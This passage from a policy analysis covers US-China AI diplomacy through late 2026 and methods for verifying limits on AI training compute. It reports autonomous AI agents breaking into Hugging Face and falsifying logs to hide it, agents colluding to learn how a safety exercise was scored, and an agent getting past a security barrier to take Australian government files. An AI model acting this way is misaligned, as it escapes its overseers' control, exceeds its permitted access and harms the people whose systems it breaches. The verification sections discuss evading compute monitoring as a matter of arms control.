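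A breakout changes this because the cheater may never face the consequences in later years. If it could win permanently after twelve months, its rival would have to discover the breach and respond within that time. Suppose the United States cheated and China noticed after three months. If China then needed six to ten months to reach the American level, its response would come nine to thirteen months after the breach. By then the United States might have moved further ahead. If China cheated, it would start from behind, so the United States would have more time to respond.

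Reciprocity works quickly enough to enforce incident reporting. If one government hides an accident, the other can withhold its next report, and neither has lost much. Reciprocity could also support a ban on a dangerous activity that gives little lasting advantage, provided each side can see whether the other has stopped. A shared norm about human control of weapons is harder to enforce this way, because a breach might become visible only during a war.

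The powers would need to set a training cap far enough below any decisive capability that a rival could notice cheating and catch up before the cheater broke out. They could start with a small, temporary limit and extend it only while both complied, so that neither risked much at once. They could also keep some chips in reserve for a response, although a cheater could use its reserve to break out. Equal reserves would reduce that danger, but the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so it would have to lock away most of its chips or let China acquire many more.

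## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

GCSP bases its claim that the powers agree about AI's deadliest risks on documents that each government wrote on its own. Agreements between the United States and China are a harder test of that claim, because both governments have to accept the same wording and may then have to act on it. From November 2023 to November 2026, they reached a few understandings about AI. Most were promises to keep talking, and neither government has yet accepted a limit on the systems its companies may build.

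### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to study the risks together, but did not promise to test, delay or limit any model.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks later and agreed to open official talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). McGuire cites this meeting as evidence that Beijing cares more about catching up than about shared risks. No second session followed before Biden left office.

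The two presidents went further in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement, and the first commitment is specific enough that a violation would be identifiable. They probably gave up little by making it, because neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. It also leaves a large gap, because if an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision, as the commitment requires.

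### Beijing, May 2026

CCTV News reports that Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 included a constructive exchange on AI and an agreement to hold talks between the two governments. By contrast, The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* mentions nothing about AI in its summary of the main US document on the visit. The topics it lists are new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports, Iran and North Korea.

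According to GCSP, Bessent told CNBC the same month that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Their interests overlap most clearly here, but neither government seems to have published such a protocol since. An effective protocol would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 two months after Bessent spoke.

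### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report repeated by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the exercise was scored.

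For diplomacy, the most important detail of the incident is its timing. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It therefore did not know it had anything to report until a week after the attack ended.

If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital network, Chinese investigators would have found a coordinated attack from American servers, with forged logs. If Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 14 July, American officials would probably have denied it in good faith, then had to retract the denial six days later. Beijing might not have believed the retraction, or might have retaliated before hearing it.

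Other agents did reach foreign and government systems. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data in June got around a security barrier that had stopped it, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions that OpenAI's agents also got into several US government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. For example, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

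Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that the two governments had agreed in principle on a channel in May, before any of the break-ins became public. The break-ins probably changed what officials wanted the channel for. Bessent was talking in May about terrorists with dangerous models, but by September the discussion had moved to incidents, including ones that no human had ordered. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, spoke of discussions about a "red telephone" like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

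### The September agreement

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced almost the same result. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, whose next round is due in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents.

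The two sides differed mainly over what to call the technology. The White House claimed that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese spokesperson quoted by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the wording Washington had adopted. China kept using "AI". This should not make the channel harder to use, since officials on both sides know which technology they mean. But it shows that the White House will describe something as agreed when Beijing has only been polite about it, which matters when an American official is the only source for an agreement.

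The leaders also described their conversation differently. In the Chinese readout, which Yicai republished, Xi called both countries major AI powers and said they should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse of AI. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation. But Al Bayan reported that Trump told reporters the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. He said both that the two leaders had talked about it at length and that they had not spent much time on it.

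Trump's remark to reporters fits McGuire's view of what China wants from AI talks. Xi's words partly fit it too, because "guarding against each other" presumably includes chip controls. But, as with the Geneva talks, China could resent the controls and still have a real worry about misuse.

The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had just held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, at its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the American side, Bessent focused on creating the channel at meetings the weekend before the summit (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This arrangement has some advantages, since trade officials meet often and have the authority to make bargains, while the Geneva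 talks stopped after one meeting. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

At the same summit, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts it cites saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

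### What the incident channel lacks

It is unclear whether the channel is open. Rudd said in early October that, as he understood it, the channel had begun to operate. But InfoCom points out that the White House gave no starting date, and on 19 November Veja still expected the details within days. Both accounts could be right if officials have exchanged telephone numbers but not agreed when to use them.

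The September 2026 announcements each devoted one sentence to the AI channel. The American and Soviet governments were more precise when they agreed in Geneva in June 1963 to set up their hotline. An annex to the agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The line was in use by the end of August.

The first thing missing is a threshold, and specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks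 that use AI. She wanted both leaders to be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Triolo's threshold would have covered the 2026 Hugging Face attack, even though the victim was not Chinese, but Chan's probably would not have, because the attack did no comparable harm. Neither threshold would clearly have covered that year's Australian break-in, which took place in a third country.

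All of them might miss a more dangerous kind of case. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report and found that AI had helped to write it. No AI agent had broken into anything, and the error was neither a research accident nor an attack. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have needed to explain the mistake to Beijing very quickly.

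A low threshold would also produce many alerts. If each government sent 200 a year and only two mattered, officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold avoids this, but the people applying it must judge the harm at the start of an incident, when they know least about it. The two governments could reduce the problem with two lists, one for immediate calls and one for a monthly exchange of minor cases.

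The second gap is staff. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical people, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The United States could use CAISI, but CAISI already tests Chinese models, which may not help it win Chinese confidence. The Cold War precedent suggests that staffing the channel could be slow. Washington and Moscow did not agree to set up permanently staffed nuclear risk reduction centres until 1987, 24 years after they set up the hotline.

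Those people could pass on only what companies had told them. Triolo notes that both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such systems exist. GCSP reports that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting, and that California requires developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control. But California's law normally gives developers 15 days to report to a state agency, and an alert that reached Beijing that late would be of little use to a hospital under attack.

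The third gap is that nothing published about the AI channel obliges a government to act after an alert, whether by stopping the agents, helping the victim or even answering the phone. By contrast, in September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and the country whose weapon it was had to do everything it could to make it harmless. A duty to answer the phone matters in practice. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary's Chinese counterpart declined his request for a call.

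Such duties would also make alerts easier to believe. A government that ordered an attack could still call it an accident. The claim is more convincing if the caller shuts the agents down, explains how to block them and hands over enough of the logs to show what they were doing. But those logs would also show a rival what the agents could do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information, and that protection is probably the hardest part to negotiate.

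### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen nine days later (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Neither government seems to have published anything about testing.

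It is also uncertain whether the promised November round took place. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting, and the leaders did discuss AI there. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. If the leaders' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen was the November round, it also had to cover trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports.

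The most important reported result of the talks is that humans should be involved in military decisions. Nearly all that is known about it comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. In Beijing's version, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both accounts. Xi's statement would cover military AI but does not mention it, and he does not claim that the two countries had agreed to do what he describes.

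Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since China accepted a narrower rule about nuclear weapons in 2024 and Xi regularly calls for human control. Still, a government that planned to hold the other side to a rule would normally want it in writing.

Bessent also gave more than one version of it. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it would cover an officer who approves a list of 50 targets in 20 seconds because the computer recommends them. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding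 will work.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. American officers face the same pressure. It would be strongest in a war between the two countries, when each would have the most reason to suspect that the other had dropped the rule.

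Trump separately told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, 2026). The next day he told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

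That was a change of tone from Trump, who had opposed "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit that same week. The change may have had domestic causes, since WGCU links it to a series of US technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), inferred that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. This seems right and would explain why the administration tightened its chip rules in the same week.

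### The three-power declaration

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They talked for 80 minutes and issued a Heads of State Declaration toward Peace. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published similar texts, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries.

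The declaration has four points, which Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump* quotes at length. As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries commit to reforming the UN so that it responds better to global challenges. They intend to produce more refined petroleum products to benefit all nations. They say that state consent and the immunities of state officials are paramount, and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one, and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

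None of the four points concerns AI. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp* describes the three leaders as almost silent on it. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports, however, that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. Russia has no leading AI laboratory, so it had little to lose by making the offer.

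The meeting nevertheless looked a little like the start of a directorate. Xi spoke of the "special responsibilities" of major countries and proposed crisis communication mechanisms, and Trump said that nuclear powers had a special responsibility for peace. For Bull, great-power status came with duties, but the declaration contains few. Only the fuel pledge offers other countries something concrete. The text does not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, which two of the signatories were fighting.

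The passage on the court comes closest to claiming a privilege. Its wording protects the officials of every state equally, but it helps Putin, for whom the court issued an arrest warrant in 2023, and supports Trump's campaign of sanctions against the court. None of the three countries has joined the court. But as permanent members of the Security Council, they can vote to send it cases from other non-member countries, and all three did so with Libya in 2011. If state consent matters as much as the declaration says, Libya's consent should have been required too. Each of the three can already veto any attempt by the Council to send the court a case against it.

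Legalised hegemony also requires other states to recognise it, and the early signs were poor. European leaders met in Berlin that day to support Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told The Korea Times that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Eyal's comment overstates the declaration, which gives no orders to anyone, but it suggests how Europeans would receive AI rules that the same three leaders had written without them.

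Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles two years later. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, repeated the statement in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. States that agree on a statement about a danger can evidently still act in almost any way afterwards, and the same may be true of statements about keeping AI under human control.

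### How far up the four levels

Several entries in the table are judgments. "Talks only" means that neither government promised to tell the other about any particular event, so the item falls below notification.

| Date | Item | Level of cooperation | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement of concern, below a shared norm | Joint text with many other states |
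| May 2024 | Geneva session | Talks only | Separate accounts |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons use | Shared norm | Both governments, in writing |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Talks only | Mainly Chinese |
| May 2026 | Protocol on terrorists | Shared norm, if it exists | Bessent |
| September 2026 | AI or SI Dialogue | Talks only | Both governments, in writing |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Notification, without published rules | Both governments, in writing |
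| November 2026 | Humans in major military operations | Shared norm, unwritten | Bessent; Beijing mentions only human control in general |
| November 2026 | Joint guardrails | Unknown | Trump |
| November 2026 | Three-power declaration | Nothing on AI | Joint text |

The table includes no verified limits or joint enforcement. The two governments agreed a norm about nuclear weapons almost two years before they agreed to notify each other of incidents, even though a norm ranks higher. A government can state a norm quickly and never define it, while a working notification channel needs offices and procedures, and the government has to admit every incident.

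The record partly supports GCSP's claim about overlapping interests. Biden and Trump disagreed about most things, yet both agreed to some version of human control and to talks with China. Agreement has come most easily where it restrained neither side. The protocol on terrorists fits the claim less well, because the two powers share that fear more clearly than any other but still have no public result.

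### A first step or close to the limit

McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still considers the talks useful for building confidence and helping both governments understand the risks.

Others see the same results as a beginning. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Sisson told VOA that she expected no breakthrough, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The Cold War offers some support for this view. The 1963 hotline looked minor, but an agreement on nuclear accidents followed in 1971 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. However, those limits may have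 owed more to near-parity in missiles than to earlier cooperation.

Finished rules for the incident channel would not settle the disagreement. McGuire could accept a list of reportable incidents and a staffed office without changing his mind, because neither would slow anyone's AI development. But if the two governments had not put even these in place by the end of 2027, the optimists' case would be much weaker.

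A duty to stop would be a better test. Suppose agents from an American data centre were attacking Chinese servers and Beijing raised the alarm. Washington would have to get the run halted within six hours and hand over enough of the logs to show that it had stopped. Beijing would have the same duty if the attack came from China. Companies would lose valuable computing time and reveal something about their systems, so the rule would involve a small restraint and a little verification. McGuire's view implies that Washington would refuse, because Beijing could use false alarms to interrupt American training, and that Beijing would not hand over the logs. If the optimists are right, officials who had handled a few real incidents would see the need for such a rule and negotiate safeguards, such as a maximum of three halts a year.

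The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the G20's own agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The summit is very unlikely to produce a duty to stop. It is more reasonable to look for a written version of what Bessent said they agreed in Shenzhen, since both leaders have supposedly accepted it already.

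## Whether breaches could be detected

A high chance of detection can make up for a weak penalty, so a cap on AI training would depend heavily on what inspectors could find. States have not yet agreed to any AI inspections, so the evidence on detection comes from designs, estimates and a few prototypes.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement might check where AI chips are, whether anyone has hidden a large data centre, how big each computing job is and what it is for, which models people are using, and what researchers are working on. These tasks get harder roughly in that order. Chips are easier to track than models or ideas because they come from factories, take up space and use electricity. Someone can copy a model file in secret, and an idea for a better training method may fit in an email. Inspectors can also compare the hours chips were available with the hours reported, since a chip working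 on a banned job cannot do its declared job at the same time.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and several distant sites may be able to train one model together. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Tracking new chips from those plants would be fairly easy, but finding the millions that companies have already bought would be much harder because nobody has kept a central record.

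Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, check their identifying numbers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think a chip register and inspections like these could be ready in less than a year, if governments let the inspectors in.

Chips could instead report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and a quick reply would show that it was nearby, since no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in current chips are safe from a capable state. Anyone who extracted a key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

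Export controls could provide a trial for methods of verifying an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests first using checks on chips' locations to enforce American export rules, then applying the experience to wider agreements. It rates these checks as not invasive, but rates audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer as relatively invasive. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access gives suppliers a reason to develop both. But the Chinese government may be slow to trust a tool that American officials first used to keep chips away from Chinese companies.

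### Six layers of checks

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how they might find out. Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and machine learning. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it covers only computing work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

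Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared jobs happened as described, whether those jobs obeyed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else on a large scale, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so strong checks on three of them achieve little if the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions.

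The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip run only approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of every job. Of all the layers, this would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust chips that the inspected country operates and may have designed. In 2020 researchers broke an Intel security component that had a high-level official certification. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

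In the second layer, separate devices called network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and inspectors could check whether the traffic matched the declared job. Companies could add some taps to existing equipment, but tapping every connection would mean redesigning hardware that manufacturers keep secret. The traffic would also have to be readable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method would supply raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would need other tools to interpret it.

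The third layer uses sensors to measure power, heat and electromagnetic signals. If chips draw more power than their declared jobs need, the operator may be hiding something. Inspectors would also repeat parts of the declared work on separate computers to see whether the results matched. Readings from outside a chip are imprecise, so this layer could miss a small violation.

The last three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems may soon do much of the work. Soviet officials hid their biological weapons programme for years despite its huge staff.

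The costs in this table come from Baker and colleagues, and the times from Scher and Thiergart, who assessed similar devices.

| Layer | What it could detect | Access needed | Does it work now? | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models a chip used | Chip designs and control of system software | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Three to five years for secure new designs; perhaps $120 billion to replace 4 million chips |
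| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit a declared job | Devices on the network, and readable traffic | Only in part | Under two years to design and test a related device; possibly millions of devices |
| Power and other sensors | Activity that declared jobs do not explain | Sensors on site, and declared code and data for repeat runs | Sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Up to one sensor per chip, or fewer with larger errors |
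| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know and will report | Regular private contact with staff | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably | Fairly cheap, with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Staff, and an agreed list of topics | Yes, with the same doubt | Fairly cheap, with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | None that the other side must grant | Yes, with the same doubt | Agencies already exist |

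Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run because they found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they also say that states could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A plausible but untested solution is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attacks by a hostile intelligence service. Research funding has also been scarce. In 2024, grants for work on one family of these devices totaled $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

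### A training cap, from chip count to reported use

If the United States and China banned any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, each government would first declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the lists with production and sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how many chips such records can account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unexplained.

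Inspectors would then look for hidden sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

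The next table combines these sizes with the earlier rate of 10²² FLOP per week for sixteen H100s. This rate is close to the chips' top speed, so real runs would take longer.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good, even if the owner hides them | 11 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner hides them | 16 weeks | 1 day |
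| 1,000 | Poor | 3 years | 11 days |
| 100 | Very poor | 31 years | 16 weeks |

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore roughly matches what satellites can find. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low for satellites to detect breaches, because someone could break it in four months with a single container of chips. Even breaches of the higher cap might go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works hard to conceal them. They add that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

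At declared sites, inspectors could first rule out chips that cannot take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips with very slow connections to the outside. These could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while training a model together. On its own, a pod would need about 24 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. Services that handle images or video might not work under such limits, so many companies would want to keep some chips outside the pods.

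For those chips, the operator would have to report how it used their time. A site with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days over 90 days. A banned run would need about 1.1 million of these, so to hide it the operator would have to misreport roughly an eighth of the site's time. If inspectors repeated 25 randomly chosen pieces of the declared work, and a repeat always exposed a false entry, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Spreading the same run over a year would cut its share of the site's time to about 3 per cent, and inspectors would then need about 100 samples for the same chance.

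In practice some false entries might pass. The operator could also report working chips as idle, and inspectors would not discover this by rerunning the declared jobs. Power meters would help only if they were accurate enough. If inspectors could not account for 10 per cent of the activity at this site, the gap would be as useful to a cheater as a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

### Inspection and secrecy

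To check a training run, inspectors may need the model's weights, code and training data, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also make a state less secure.

Governments that fear sabotage may also not want to tell each other where their data centres are. Baker and colleagues consider this a smaller problem than exposing models, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They also think data centres could be protected against attack.

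Military computing is harder to open to inspection. Each government would probably ask to exempt some sites used by its armed forces or intelligence agencies. But a government could use an exempt site with 10,000 chips to complete a banned training run in sixteen weeks. The governments could limit exemptions to much smaller sites, or let inspectors measure power use and network connections at military sites without seeing the work.

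The proposed remedies are meant to give inspectors answers without showing them the underlying information. One is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that keeps data encrypted and lets only an agreed program use it. A company could submit a model, inspectors could submit a safety test, and both would receive only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions, and AISI has tried the technique in a pilot with Anthropic. It could also help show that the model a company submits for testing is the one its customers use. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Tests of dangerous abilities are also crude, so inspectors might confirm they have the right model and still misjudge what it can do.

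Another remedy is a small "trusted cluster" to rerun declared computing jobs. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. If only "pass" or "fail" came out, nobody could carry away a model. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as unfinished work. Human inspectors could ask better follow-up questions than a fixed test allows, but they would remember what they saw. AI inspectors could have their memories wiped, but they may not be reliable enough yet, and each government would want to know who had trained them.

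The 128-chip pods are probably the most useful remedy in the near term because no model or code has to leave the company's control. They do need physical access and some new networking equipment.

### Checking research

A cap on computing would still let researchers find ways to build more capable AI with less of it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, examines whether governments could verify a ban on some of that research. Scher describes 28 possible methods but leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

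The ban would be easiest to check at known companies. Full-time auditors could work there, much as regulators have kept inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978. AI tools could read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also review training on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This might catch secret work done elsewhere, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team might have to use a large, monitored cluster to test its idea properly.

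The small experiments themselves would be harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Improvements in training data would also be difficult to define and detect.

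Governments might detect breaches by monitoring AI researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to interview and monitor in other ways. Criminalising the research would deter many more, and he guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Some of the methods, such as software that monitors researchers' computers, could also help a government suppress dissent or legitimate science.

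Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly once AI systems can do most research themselves. A hidden project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts who might reveal it. He is unsure how well governments could check a research ban. His evidence suggests that they could enforce one fairly well at large companies but would have little assurance about a small secret team.

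### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The table of hidden sites describes only today's methods. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about two years a hidden site with 1,000 chips could do in sixteen weeks what now takes 10,000 chips. Satellites would probably miss a site that small. Faster chips would shrink it further.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones would hold up better, because inspectors would already know those chips existed.

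Distributed training can also make breaches harder to detect. Two sites with 5,000 chips each might escape satellite detection, even if together they match a site that satellites would find. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. They add that a limit on initial training is a less reliable guide to danger when developers can improve a finished model with further training or give it more computing time for each problem.

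Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could block a particular ability indefinitely, but they think verification could delay its spread while governments prepare defences against it. This is a more modest aim than the draft treaty's.

Adding chips could shorten the time a cheater needs to catch up, even if algorithms did not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. At the start, a follower six months behind would need a year of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond, so both sides would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

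In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling them makes the agreement not worthwhile even at the start. Gan assumed the model's inputs and did not estimate them from data, so the exact months mean little. The more convincing result is that a freeze on training gets harder to police if both countries keep buying chips, which is a good reason to limit chip production as well.

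### What present methods could support

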